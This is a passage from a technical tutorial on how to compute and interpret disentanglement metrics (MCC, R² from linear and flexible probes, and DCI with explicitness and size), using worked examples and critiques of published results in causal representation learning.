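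If the evaluator aligns by least-squares regression instead of CCA, the weak MCC is closely related to R². The correlation between a factor and its best linear prediction from all the codes is the *multiple correlation* R, whose square is the fraction of variance explained. If all factors are predicted equally well, a weak MCC of 0.9 corresponds to an R² of 0.81, so the same codes look better when the weak MCC is reported. Li and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using MCC without alignment to measure the recovery of single factors and R² after alignment to measure the recovery of the whole block.

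*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* claims that MCC ≤ R ≤ R², and concludes that MCC is the more conservative score. The second inequality is backwards, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. MCC and R² are both at most R, but either can be larger than the other. For the diagonal mixtures, MCC is 0.71 and R² is 1. When each code equals one factor plus enough noise to lower their correlation to 0.8, MCC is 0.8 and R² is 0.64.

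In published results, MCC can be lower or higher than R². Sun, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multi-Modal Biomedical Observations*, tested four methods on modified images of digits and clothing. Their own method had an MCC of 0.85 and an R² of 0.90, while CausalVAE had an MCC of 0.74 and an R² of 0.50.

### Separate samples for fitting and scoring

With ten factors and ten codes, the alignment has 110 free parameters, including the shifts. If it is fitted and scored on the same small sample, it will partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. To avoid this, *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* computes the linear map on half of the data and applies it to the other half.

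The matching also picks the most favourable option, so the same precaution makes sense there. An evaluator can choose the pairs on the first half and average their correlations on the second. It is best to keep the sign of each correlation from the first half too, because a pair that matched by accident then averages zero on the second half, whereas taking absolute values again would give it a small positive score. These precautions matter little with thousands of samples and ten codes, but they do matter when there are many codes relative to the number of samples.

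### What a value of 1 establishes

When there are as many codes as factors and the sample is large, a Pearson MCC of 1 means that every matched correlation is 1 or −1. Each factor then has its own code, which is a constant multiple of the factor plus a shift. This is recovery in the strictest class. For continuous factors, a Spearman MCC of 1 means that each code is an increasing or decreasing function of its factor.

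The relation holds for the distribution of factors that the evaluator sampled. If every disc in the sample lies in the left half of the image, the score gives no evidence about discs on the right.

No trained encoder reaches an MCC of exactly 1, and the meaning of a score slightly below 1 depends on whether the factors are independent. If they are, and a code has a correlation of r with its factor, the other factors together can account for at most 1 − r² of the code's variance. This is about 2% at r = 0.99 and almost 10% at r = 0.95. If the factors are correlated, the bound no longer holds, and a code that mixes them can still score close to 1.

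Sun and colleagues describe an MCC of 1 as perfect identifiability up to component-wise transformations, which is what their theorem guarantees. With Pearson's correlation, an MCC of 1 does imply such recovery, but the cubed codes also recover the factors in this sense and score below 1.

### Why middling values are hard to read

Joshi and colleagues count MCC as reliable when the factors are independent and there are as many codes as factors. That judgment is reasonable for telling full recovery from chance, but less helpful for the many published values between 0.5 and 0.95.

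Rotation is the simplest kind of mixing. Rotating independent, standardised position and size by an angle θ gives the codes

cos θ · z₁ + sin θ · z₂ and −sin θ · z₁ + cos θ · z₂.

Each code has a correlation of cos θ with one factor and sin θ with the other, ignoring signs. The MCC is therefore cos θ for θ up to 45 degrees.

| Rotation | MCC | Share of each code's variance from the other factor |
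|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0% |
| 10° | 0.98 | 3% |
| 20° | 0.94 | 12% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 25% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 50% |

Beyond 45 degrees the best matching swaps the two codes and the score rises again, reaching 1 at 90 degrees.

The score falls slowly at first. After a rotation of 20 degrees, MCC is still high at 0.94, even though a change in size moves the first code 36% as much as an equal change in position does. Adjusting that code to move the disc would also visibly resize it. The cubed codes keep every factor separate but score only 0.775 by Pearson's correlation, so Pearson MCC ranks the entangled encoder above the one that separates the factors.

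The lowest score for a rotation depends on the number of factors. If every code is an equal mix of all d independent factors, with varying signs, each correlation has absolute value 1/√d, so the MCC is also 1/√d. This equals 0.71 for two factors, 0.45 for five, 0.32 for ten and 0.22 for 20. An MCC of 0.75 is therefore barely above the equal mix with two factors but far above it with 20. Scores from benchmarks with different numbers of factors are not directly comparable, so a paper can help its readers by printing 1/√d beside the score.

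For rotations, the MCC is at least 1/√d, and a typical random rotation scores higher because the matching can use the larger correlations. Other invertible mixes can score lower. Suppose the first code is position and the second is position plus a tenth of size. Subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by ten recovers size exactly, but the second code's correlation with size is 0.10, and the MCC is 0.55. If all d codes are nearly copies of one factor, the score approaches 1/d.

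In the light tunnel, Contrastive CRL scored 0.285 with five factors, well below the 0.45 that an equal mix of five independent factors would have scored. Dependence between the factors makes this comparison less exact, but the encoder probably did something worse than rotate them, such as lose information or use several codes for the same factor.

### Print the matrix

The mean also does not show which factors the encoder recovered poorly. With ten factors, an MCC of 0.95 could mean that every code has a correlation of 0.95 with its factor, or that nine codes are perfect and one has a correlation of 0.5. The difference matters because the second encoder may be excellent for every purpose that does not involve the tenth factor.

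The following four encoders all have a Pearson MCC of 0.775 on four independent Gaussian factors.

| Encoder | Matched Pearson correlations | Spearman MCC | Weak MCC | Largest unmatched correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each code is the cube of one factor | 0.775 for all four | 1 | 0.775 | 0 |
| The codes rotate the factors in pairs, by about 39° | 0.775 for all four | 0.76 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Each code is one factor plus Gaussian noise with two-thirds of its variance | 0.775 for all four | 0.76 | 0.775 | 0 |
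| Three codes are exact and the fourth is almost pure Gaussian noise | 1, 1, 1 and 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.775 | 0 |

The first encoder satisfies a theorem that allows a separate function per factor, and the second satisfies one that allows an affine mix. The third has the right structure but is imprecise, and the fourth has lost a factor. Comparing the variants of the score identifies the first two encoders. It doesn't distinguish the third from the fourth, but the correlation matrix shows that difference clearly.

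Anyone who reports an MCC should therefore also print the correlation matrix, with its columns reordered to put the matched pairs on the diagonal. A low value on the diagonal suggests that a factor has no good code, and a high value off the diagonal suggests mixing if the factors are independent. In the 3 by 3 example, the matching assigns code 1 to size, with a correlation of 0.65, even though code 1 correlates more strongly with position, at 0.70. Readers can't see this from the average of 0.73. When there are too many factors to print the full matrix, the lowest matched correlation and the highest unmatched one are a reasonable substitute.

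## R²: computing it and reading it

MCC compares factors and codes in pairs, while evaluators use R² to test whether the codes together determine a factor. They train a *probe*, a separate model that predicts one factor from all the codes, and report the share of the factor's variance that the probe explains. The meaning of the result depends on how flexible the probe is, so two papers that report R² may be testing different claims.

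### The procedure

1. Split the n samples into a training set and a test set. Joshi and colleagues use 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. For each factor z_i, fit a probe p_i on the training set that predicts z_i from all m codes.
3. On the test set, compute

   R²_i = 1 − Σ (z_i − p_i(ẑ))² / Σ (z_i − z̄_i)²,

   where both sums run over the test samples and z̄_i is the factor's mean there.
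4. Average the d values.

The denominator is the squared error of always guessing the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does only as well as guessing the mean scores 0. The score has no lower limit, because a probe can do arbitrarily worse than the mean on samples it was not fitted to.

For example, suppose 50 codes are pure Gaussian noise and an evaluator fits a linear probe on 100 samples. With 50 adjustable weights, the probe can fit many chance correlations in those samples and reach a training R² of about 0.5, which would look like partial recovery of the factor. The correlations do not recur in new samples, where the weights only add error. On a large test set, the mean squared error is about twice the factor's variance, so R² is about −1.

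Yao and colleagues warn that nonlinear probes can give R² values outside the range from 0 to 1. With the formula above, R² never exceeds 1, but it can fall below 0 on new data, even for linear probes. Values above 1 can arise if one instead divides the variance of the predictions by the variance of the factor, because a bad probe's predictions may vary more than the factor does.

As with MCC, averaging in the last step can hide a factor that the encoder recovered poorly. In one experiment, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder on pairs of images that differed only in their hues, so the encoder should have kept all three coordinates of the object's position as content. The average R² for position was 0.59, but the separate values were 0.81, 0.81 and 0.15. The encoder had largely lost one coordinate, and the researchers could not explain why. Negative values distort an average even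 more. If nine factors score 1 and one scores −6, the average is 0.3.

Discrete factors without an order need a different score. Von Kügelgen and colleagues predict the object's class with logistic regression, a linear method for categories, and print the result beside the R² values. Its lowest value is 0.14, the score expected from guessing among seven equally common classes. A value of 0.14 therefore indicates no information in the class column but some information in the R² columns.

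### What a linear probe certifies

A linear probe predicts each factor as a weighted sum of the codes plus a constant. If R² is 1 for every factor, then

z = Bẑ + c

for some matrix B and constant vector c, so the factors are an affine function of the codes. If there are also as many codes as factors, and no factor is itself a weighted sum of the others, B must be invertible. The codes are then an affine mix of the factors, which is exactly what a theorem about affine recovery promises.

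A linear R² of 1 is no evidence that each code matches a single factor, because every rotation scores 1, including the earlier 45-degree example. Joshi and colleagues note that a linear R² does not distinguish affine recovery from recovery up to order and scale.

When the factors are independent, comparing each factor's linear R² with its squared correlation with the matched code can reveal the mixing. For the 45-degree rotation these are 1 and 0.5, so half of the explained variance comes from the other code. For a code that is the cube of its factor, both are 0.6, so the other codes contribute nothing.

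A linear R² of 1 also doesn't show that the factors are easy to extract from noisy codes. The earlier encoder's codes are position and position plus a tenth of size. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each code, R² drops from 1 to 0.99 for position but to 0.33 for size, because extracting size means subtracting two nearly equal numbers and magnifying the difference, including its noise. With the same noise, the rotated codes still give an R² of 0.99 for both factors, so a benchmark without noise would miss this difference between the encoders.

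### What a flexible probe certifies

Many theorems allow the codes to be a nonlinear function of the factors, and for these a linear probe is too strict. The usual alternatives are a small neural network and *kernel ridge regression*. In its most common form, kernel ridge regression predicts a factor from the similarity between a new sample's codes and those of each training sample:

p(ẑ) = Σ_k α_k exp(−γ‖ẑ − ẑ⁽ᵏ⁾‖²).

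The constant γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. The method chooses the weights α_k to fit the training data, with a penalty that discourages erratic functions. The evaluator should first scale all codes to the same variance, because similarity depends on distance and a code with a small range would otherwise have almost no influence. The evaluator should also choose γ and the size of the penalty on separate validation data, not on the test set.

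No probe can beat the average value of the factor among all cases with the same codes. Yao and colleagues use this best possible prediction to define R² without reference to any particular probe:

R² = Var(E[z_i | ẑ]) / Var(z_i),

where E[z_i | ẑ] is that average. (They state it for one code at a time.) Replacing the codes with any invertible function of them, however convoluted, leaves this quantity unchanged. A high R² from a flexible probe therefore shows that the information is present somewhere in the codes, in any arrangement. Yao and colleagues call R² "a metric for predictability, not for identifiability".

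Even the raw observation can score close to 1 with a strong probe. The supervised reference models on CausalVerse and the light tunnel did this, since they were in effect strong probes on raw pixels. A trained encoder that matches their scores under an equally strong probe has preserved the factors, but so would an encoder that returned its input unchanged. Scoring the raw observation with the same probe is therefore a necessary baseline.

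The baseline can also beat the codes. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the codes that three large pretrained models produce from a cell's gene activity. The probes predicted which genetic change each cell had received, so the score was classification accuracy instead of R², but the comparison with a baseline works the same way. All three models did worse than principal component analysis, a standard method that summarises the raw measurements by the directions in which they vary most. They conclude that the pretrained models made the information harder to access. A linear probe alone can't rule out that the models discarded some of it. A flexible probe on the same codes would help to settle this.

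### How much the choice of probe matters

Von Kügelgen and colleagues scored the same image encoders with both kinds of probe. One encoder learned from pairs of large crops of the same picture. Cropping changes the positions of objects but not their colours, so the encoder should keep hue and discard position. They scored the encoder's final output and an earlier layer.

| Layer | Factor | R², kernel ridge | R², linear |
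|---|---|---|---|
| Final output, 8 codes | background hue | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Final output, 8 codes | object hue | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Earlier layer, 100 codes | background hue | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Earlier layer, 100 codes | object hue | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The final output determines the background hue completely, yet a linear probe explains only a fifth of the hue's variance. Someone who saw only the linear score would conclude that the encoder had discarded the hue. In the earlier layer, the linear probe does almost as well as the flexible one. Part of the reason may be that a linear probe's capacity grows with the number of codes, from nine adjustable numbers with eight codes to 101 with 100 codes.

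A low score from a flexible probe is ambiguous too. The codes may lack the information, or the probe may be too weak or have too few samples to find it. Joshi and colleagues recommend at least about 500 samples for R² when the codes are nonlinear functions of the factors. If R² is still rising as the evaluator enlarges the probe or adds samples, it is too early to call the information missing. (Eastwood and colleagues turn the dependence on probe capacity into a score of its own, *explicitness*, which extends DCI.)

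Papers should therefore name the probe next to the score. Even Joshi and colleagues are inconsistent about which probe they use. They define R² with a linear regression but attribute one of their results to a nonlinear probe.

### Testing a block

A flexible probe is naturally suited to testing claims about blocks of factors. To recover the content as a block, the codes must contain "all and only" the information about it, as von Kügelgen and colleagues put it. The evaluator must therefore check that the probe can predict the content from the codes and that it cannot predict the style. Both R² scores are needed, because an encoder that returns the whole image passes the first check and one that returns a constant passes the second.

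Their simulation had five content and five style factors. They trained encoders with five codes on four versions of the data and scored each encoder with both kinds of probe.

| Data | Content: kernel ridge | Content: linear | Style: kernel ridge | Style: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, all style factors change within a pair | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Independent factors, each style factor changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
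| As above, with dependence inside each block | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| As above, with style also depending on content | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The encoders pass the first check in every version, even with a linear probe, which is more than the theorem guarantees. In the first two versions they also nearly pass the second check, although kernel ridge regression detects a slight trace of style that the linear probe misses.

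The two high style scores have different causes. In the third version, content and style are still independent, so an R² of 0.37 means that the codes contain information about style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trace this to spare capacity. Because the content factors now depend on one another, three codes can capture nearly all their variation, and the training objective rewards the encoder for filling the remaining two with something that varies. Using fewer codes should reduce the problem. The score rises further in the fourth version because content predicts style, as explained earlier.

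With several blocks, the two checks become a table of R² values with one row per block of codes and one column per block of factors. Recovery requires values near 1 for matching blocks and, if the blocks are independent, near 0 elsewhere. CITRIS met neither condition in the light tunnel.

### Regressing the codes on the factors

Reversing the regression tests more directly whether the codes contain only the content. The evaluator predicts each code from the content factors and computes the share of the code's variance that they explain. Suppose the content is position and size, and an encoder returns one code each for position, size and colour. The codes predict the content perfectly, but if colour is independent of position and size, those two factors explain none of the third code's variance, which reveals the extra information.

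The reverse regression also finds information that the usual direction misses. Suppose a code contains the square of a Gaussian style factor with mean zero. No probe can predict the factor from the code better than by guessing the mean, because positive and negative values are equally likely. R² for style is therefore 0, although the code reveals the factor's magnitude. Regressing the code on content exposes this style information, because content cannot fully explain the code. The test remains valid when content predicts style, since content still fully explains any code that depends only on content.

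An R² close to 1 for content shows only that the codes determine the content, though von Kügelgen and colleagues interpret it as evidence of a one-to-one mapping between the two. If flexible probes reach 1 in both directions, the codes and the content determine each other, which is the invertible relationship that block recovery requires.

When the regression predicts codes from factors, the choice of input factors matters. If the generator adds no noise, the full set of factors determines the image and therefore any code computed from it. A strong enough probe given all the factors will then score 1 for any encoder, including one that returns raw pixels. The regression becomes informative when the probe is given only the factors a code is supposed to depend on. To test a claim about single factors, the evaluator predicts each code from one factor at a time.

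### Five encoders compared

The table below assumes ten independent standard Gaussian factors, ten codes, unlimited samples and an ideal flexible probe. The first two score columns give the mean R² for predicting the factors from all the codes. The last column gives the mean R² when a flexible probe predicts each code from the single factor that predicts it best.

| Encoder | Factors from codes, linear | Factors from codes, flexible | Code from one factor, flexible |
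|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: each code equals one factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation: the codes rotate the factors in pairs by 45° | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cube: each code is the cube of one factor | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation, then cube | 0.6 | 1 | 0.35 |
| One factor lost: nine exact codes and one of pure noise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The linear probe gives the cube a lower score than the encoder that has lost a factor, although cubing loses no information. The flexible probe corrects this, but it gives the first four encoders the same score. Using both probes separates the linear encoders from the nonlinear ones, but it does not distinguish the cube from the rotated cube, which mixes the factors. The evaluator can tell these two apart with the reverse regression or a Spearman correlation matrix.

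As with MCC, the mean in the last row does not distinguish a lost factor from noise in every code. Adding noise with a ninth of the factor's variance to each code would also give 0.9. Joshi and colleagues find that an encoder that keeps m of d independent factors has a mean R² of about m/d. Losing one factor therefore lowers the mean less when a benchmark has more factors. With 20 factors, the mean would still be 0.95.

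### MCC for single factors, R² for blocks

The 2026 paper by Li and colleagues illustrates current practice by pairing MCC with a theorem about single factors and R² with a theorem about the whole block. Their method can recover each factor individually if the disturbance from factor-dependent noise is small enough and each factor has a sufficiently distinct effect on the observations. When they cannot guarantee that the disturbance is small enough, they prove only that the codes lie close to some smooth invertible function of all the factors together.

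Li and colleagues test the two results on separate synthetic data sets, using the same network and training objective for both. For the first, they also plot each factor against each code. For the second, they don't report MCC because they have no theorem about single factors in that case. Their method scores higher on both data sets than five earlier methods and two reduced versions of itself.

R² also depends on how Li and colleagues align the codes with the factors before computing it, which they do not specify when they describe the score. The second theorem allows any smooth invertible function, so a linear alignment could give a low R² to codes that satisfy the theorem. The alignment maps codes to factors, whereas the theorem bounds the distance from the codes to a function of the factors. A flexible regression of the codes on the factors would estimate that distance more directly,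 although it would not check that the function is invertible.

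## DCI: computing it and reading it

A high R² from a flexible probe shows that the codes contain a factor, but not which codes contain it. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed looking inside the probe for that information. They measure how much each code contributes to the prediction of each factor, and compute three scores:

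- **Disentanglement (D)** is high when each code helps to predict only one factor.
- **Completeness (C)** is high when the probe for each factor needs only one code.
- **Informativeness (I)** measures how well the codes predict the factors.

A representation can score high on D and low on C, or the reverse. If two codes both copy the disc's position, D is high because each code concerns a single factor, but C is low because position is spread over two codes. If a single code is the sum of position and size, the probes for both factors rely on that code alone, so C is high and D is low.

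### The construction

The calculation starts from standardised factors and codes, with mean zero and variance one.

1. For each factor z_j, train a probe that predicts it from all m codes.
2. Extract from each probe a non-negative *importance* R_ij, the contribution of code i to the prediction of factor j. The result is a matrix with one row per code and one column per factor.
3. For D, divide each row by its total to get shares P_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik, and compute

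   D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_d P_ij.

   This is 1 minus the entropy of the row. Taking the logarithm to base d makes the largest possible entropy 1, so D_i runs from 0 (equally important for all factors) to 1 (important for one only). The overall score is the weighted average D = Σ_i ρ_i D_i, where ρ_i is the share of all importance in the matrix that belongs to code i.
4. For C, do the same with the columns. With Q_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_kj,

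   C_j = 1 + Σ_i Q_ij log_m Q_ij,

   and C is the average over the d factors.
5. For I, measure each probe's prediction error on test data and average over the factors.

The weights ρ_i keep "dead" codes, which don't help predict any factor, from affecting D. Weighting can change the score a lot. When Eastwood and Williams scored the ten codes of a principal component analysis, the plain average of D_i was 0.39 but the weighted average was 0.29, because the probes relied most on the more mixed codes.

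Whether a higher I is better depends on the paper. Eastwood and Williams define I as the root-mean-square error divided by the factor's standard deviation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the mean. For a single factor, R² is 1 minus the square of this number. Eastwood and colleagues instead define I as 1 minus the loss, so 1 is perfect.

### A matrix worked by hand

Suppose an encoder has three codes for two factors, and the probes give these importances:

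| | Position | Size | Row total | Weight ρ_i | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Code 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Code 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

The entropy of the first row, with logarithms to base 2, is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47,

so D₁ = 0.53. The shares in the second row are 1/6 and 5/6, which give 0.35. The third code helps only with size and scores 1. The weighted average is

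D = 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.57.

For C, the logarithms have base 3 because there are three codes. The position column scores 0.70 and the size column, which is spread over all three codes, scores 0.14, so C is their average, 0.42. Adding a dead fourth code would leave D unchanged but raise C to 0.54, only because the base of the logarithm would be 4.

### A steep scale

In this example, nine-tenths of the first code's importance is for position, yet the code scores only 0.53. Entropy rises steeply once a second factor has a nonzero share, so even a little mixing lowers the score substantially. The size of the drop also depends on the number of factors in the benchmark and on how the remaining importance is divided among them.

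| Largest share in the row | D_i, two factors | D_i, ten factors, rest on one other factor | D_i, ten factors, rest spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

A code that mixes two factors equally gets a D of 0 on a benchmark with two factors and 0.70 on one with ten, so a D of 0.7 on the ten-factor benchmark can mean that every code is an even mixture of two factors. As with MCC, scores from benchmarks with different numbers of factors are not comparable.

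An importance of 0.9 also need not mean 90% of the variance. Suppose a linear probe reads position and size from two codes that are a rotation of them by an angle θ. The probe's weights have absolute values cos θ and sin θ. One can use either these values or their squares as importances, but only the squares equal the shares of each factor's variance that the two codes explain.

| Rotation | MCC | D from absolute weights | D from squared weights |
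|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

D reacts much more strongly than MCC to slight mixing. This helps detect small departures from a clean match but leaves little room to distinguish moderate from complete mixing. The last two columns describe the same encoder and probe, so a value of D is hard to interpret unless the paper defines its importances.

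### What perfect scores certify

Eastwood and colleagues proved a link between perfect scores and two of the equivalence classes. They require each column of R to sum to 1. If there are d codes and d factors, and D = C = 1, then R must be a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. This is because C = 1 leaves exactly one non-zero entry in each column, so R has d non-zero entries in total. D = 1 allows at most one in each of the d rows, so every row must contain exactly one.

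A permutation matrix shows only which codes the probes use. To draw a conclusion about the codes themselves, the theorem also requires perfect prediction, I = 1, and a suitable probe:

- **Linear probe.** If the factors are an exact linear function of the codes, and the importances are the absolute weights divided by their column totals, the codes equal the factors up to order and sign.
- **Nonlinear probe.** If the probe is invertible and differentiable, and R_ij is zero exactly when the probe for factor j ignores code i, then each code is an invertible function of one factor.

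D alone certifies much less. Ten codes that all copy position have D = 1, although nine of the ten factors are missing. D and C together don't measure how precisely the codes capture the factors. Suppose each code is its own factor plus independent noise with 99 times the factor's variance. With unlimited data, each factor's linear probe still gives weight only to that factor's code, so D = C = 1, but R² is 0.01.

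The nonlinear result is also hard to apply, because none of the flexible probes that Eastwood and colleagues use is known to satisfy all its conditions. For neural networks, they compute importances with SAGE, which measures how much a code improves predictions on average. A code that helps on some samples and hurts on others can get an importance of zero even though the probe uses it. Random forests have built-in importances without this defect, but their predictions change in steps, so they are not invertible. For these probes, D = C = I = 1 is good evidence of recovery but not proof. The theorem also gives no bound for scores just below 1.

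Despite these limits, DCI can distinguish encoders that R² cannot. The table below adds D to the R² comparison of the five encoders, under the same assumptions.

| Encoder | D | I as R², linear probe | I as R², flexible probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation in pairs by 45° | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Cube of each factor | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Rotation, then cube | 0.70 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Nine exact codes and one of pure noise | 1 with absolute linear weights | 0.9 | 0.9 |

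D separates the cube from the rotated cube but misses the lost factor in the last row, which I reveals.

Eastwood and Williams point out that D and C are not meaningful under the rotation problem of factor analysis, which arises, for example, with a linear generator and independent standard Gaussian factors. Both scores then depend on which rotation the encoder learned, though the I score remains valid. One could first align the codes with the factors, as in the weak MCC, but they reject this because the true factors would not be available when the model is in use.

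### The same codes under different probes

Eastwood and Williams tested their scores on 200,000 rendered images of a teapot with five independent factors: the horizontal viewing angle (azimuth), the elevation, and the red, green and blue components of its colour. They held out some combinations of factors for a separate test and trained four encoders with ten codes each. The encoders were principal component analysis (PCA); a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which learns codes from which it can reconstruct the image; a β-VAE, which also pushes the codes to be simple and independent; and InfoGAN, in which one network generates images from codes and a second must recover the codes from the images.

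Each encoder was scored with two probes, lasso and a random forest. *Lasso* is linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. The importance of a code is the absolute value of its weight. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the samples by comparing one code at a time with a threshold. The importance of a code is its share of all the splits in the forest.

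| Encoder | D: Lasso | D: forest | C: Lasso | C: forest | Error: Lasso | Error: forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Switching the probe from Lasso to a random forest raises the β-VAE's D from 0.66 to 0.90, though its codes stay the same. InfoGAN's lead over the β-VAE shrinks from 0.09 to 0.01, and its prediction error goes from the lowest of the four models to the highest of the three neural networks. Two papers may therefore report D scores of 0.66 and 0.90 for equally good encoders.

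Part of the difference comes from the azimuth, which is circular. InfoGAN represents it with three codes that resemble a sine, a cosine and a step, which a forest can combine properly but a linear probe cannot. For the β-VAE, the azimuth error falls from 0.80 with Lasso to 0.18 with the forest, so R² rises from 0.36 to 0.97. C for the azimuth remains low with both probes, at 0.14 and 0.28. Some loss of C is unavoidable because a circular factor needs at least two codes.

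Later work added more versions of DCI. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses *gradient boosted trees*, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. It trains them with scikit-learn's default settings on 10,000 samples and tests them on 5,000. Eastwood and colleagues use forests of 100 trees, where Eastwood and Williams used ten, and measure importance by how much the splits on a code reduce the error instead of by counting splits. A paper that reports "DCI" without naming the probe and the importance measure omits most of what determines the score.

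### Normalisation and lost factors

The two original definitions of importance also differ in scale. Absolute Lasso weights for a given factor can add up to any number, including zero if the codes do not predict it at all. Shares of splits always add up to 1, even for a factor that the codes do not contain. The choice of normalisation can change D from its best value to its worst, but *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) describes DCI "supposing appropriate normalization for R" without saying which normalisation is appropriate.

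If an encoder has a single code that exactly copies position, one of ten independent factors, a Lasso probe gives the code a weight of 1 for position and, with enough data, 0 for the other nine factors. The single row of R is then (1, 0, …, 0), so D = 1.

If boosted trees replace Lasso, the code is still useless for predicting size, but at their default settings the trees keep splitting even on noise. Every split uses the only code available. Once the importances for each factor are scaled to sum to 1, as scikit-learn does automatically, the code has an importance of 1 for all ten factors. Its row is (1, 1, …, 1), so D = 0.

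By the definition of disentanglement, D = 1 is the correct answer, because the code depends on one factor only. D = 0 results from treating chance splits as evidence that the code contains the other nine factors. But an encoder that has lost nine of ten factors should not pass an evaluation on the strength of D = 1 either. I settles the matter, since the mean R² is 0.1 with either probe. (C cannot be computed with a single code, because logarithms to base 1 do not exist.)

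The same effect appears in milder form when an encoder copies m of d independent factors exactly. Assume that the probes for the lost factors spread their importance evenly over the m codes. After normalisation, each code has an importance of 1 for its own factor and 1/m for each lost factor, and the formula for D simplifies to

D = (m/d) log_d m.

With ten factors, D is 0.86 for nine codes, 0.72 for eight, 0.35 for five and 0.06 for two. With absolute Lasso weights, D is 1 in all four cases. If the encoder has nine exact codes and a tenth code that is pure noise, as in the last row of the earlier table, normalisation lowers D from 1 to 0.87.

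This probably explains a contradiction in the preprint of Joshi and colleagues' stress test (which appeared at a conference in August 2026). They prove that if an encoder copies some independent factors perfectly and drops the rest, D and C approach 1 as the sample grows. The proof assumes that dropped factors have an importance of about zero for every code, so they vanish from the weighted averages. But in their plot of this case, with ten factors, D declines steadily as the encoder drops more of them, and they cite the proposition to explain the plot.

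The proof holds for absolute Lasso weights. By the formula above, importances that sum to 1 for each factor should give a steady decline. Joshi and colleagues attribute the scores to a Lasso probe in one passage and call them tree-based in another, so the preprint may combine a proof about one version of DCI with an experiment on the other. They do not give this explanation, and confirming it would require the importance matrices from the experiment.

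A simple safeguard is to multiply each normalised column by the R² that its probe achieves on test data, counting negative values as zero. Factors that the codes do not predict then have almost no weight in D. For the single code that copies position, this gives D = 1 with trees as well as with Lasso. When prediction is perfect, every R² is 1 and the matrix is unchanged, so the theorem on perfect scores still applies. Printing R, with R² below each column, lets readers check this.

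### Explicitness and size

Eastwood and colleagues added two scores to the original three. *Explicitness* (E) measures how simple a probe can be and still extract what the codes contain. The evaluator trains a series of probes of increasing capacity, κ₁ < … < κ_T, and plots the test loss against capacity. For a forest, capacity can be the maximum depth of the trees. Let A be the area between this curve and the lowest loss that the encoder reaches, up to the capacity at which it reaches it. Then

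E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)],

where ℓ_b is the loss of a baseline such as guessing the mean, and ℓ* is the best possible loss, usually zero. The denominator is the area under a straight line that falls from the baseline to the best loss over the full range of capacities, so an encoder whose loss follows that line has E = 0. An encoder has E = 1 if the smallest probe already does as well as any larger one.

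Suppose the capacities are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the baseline loss is 1 and the best possible loss is 0. If the losses are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, the area is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5 and the denominator is 2, so E = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

E measures ease of use relative to the encoder's own best result. An encoder that outputs pure noise has a loss of 1 at every probe capacity, so its lowest loss occurs at the smallest probe and E = 1. A high E therefore means little without a high I. If E = I = 1, the smallest probe is linear, and there are as many codes as factors, then the encoder has recovered the factors up to an invertible linear mix. If D = C = 1 as well, it has recovered them up to order and sign.

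*Size* (S) is the number of factors divided by the number of codes, d/m. Eastwood and colleagues report it because larger encoders tend to score higher on I and E. They trained autoencoders with different numbers of codes on the photographs in MPI3D, which has seven factors:

| Codes | S | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
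| 500 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

When the number of codes increases from ten to 500, informativeness (I) hardly changes, but explicitness (E) rises from 0.72 to 0.93. At least part of that rise comes from the linear probe's extra weights.

### Scores on MPI3D and Cars3D

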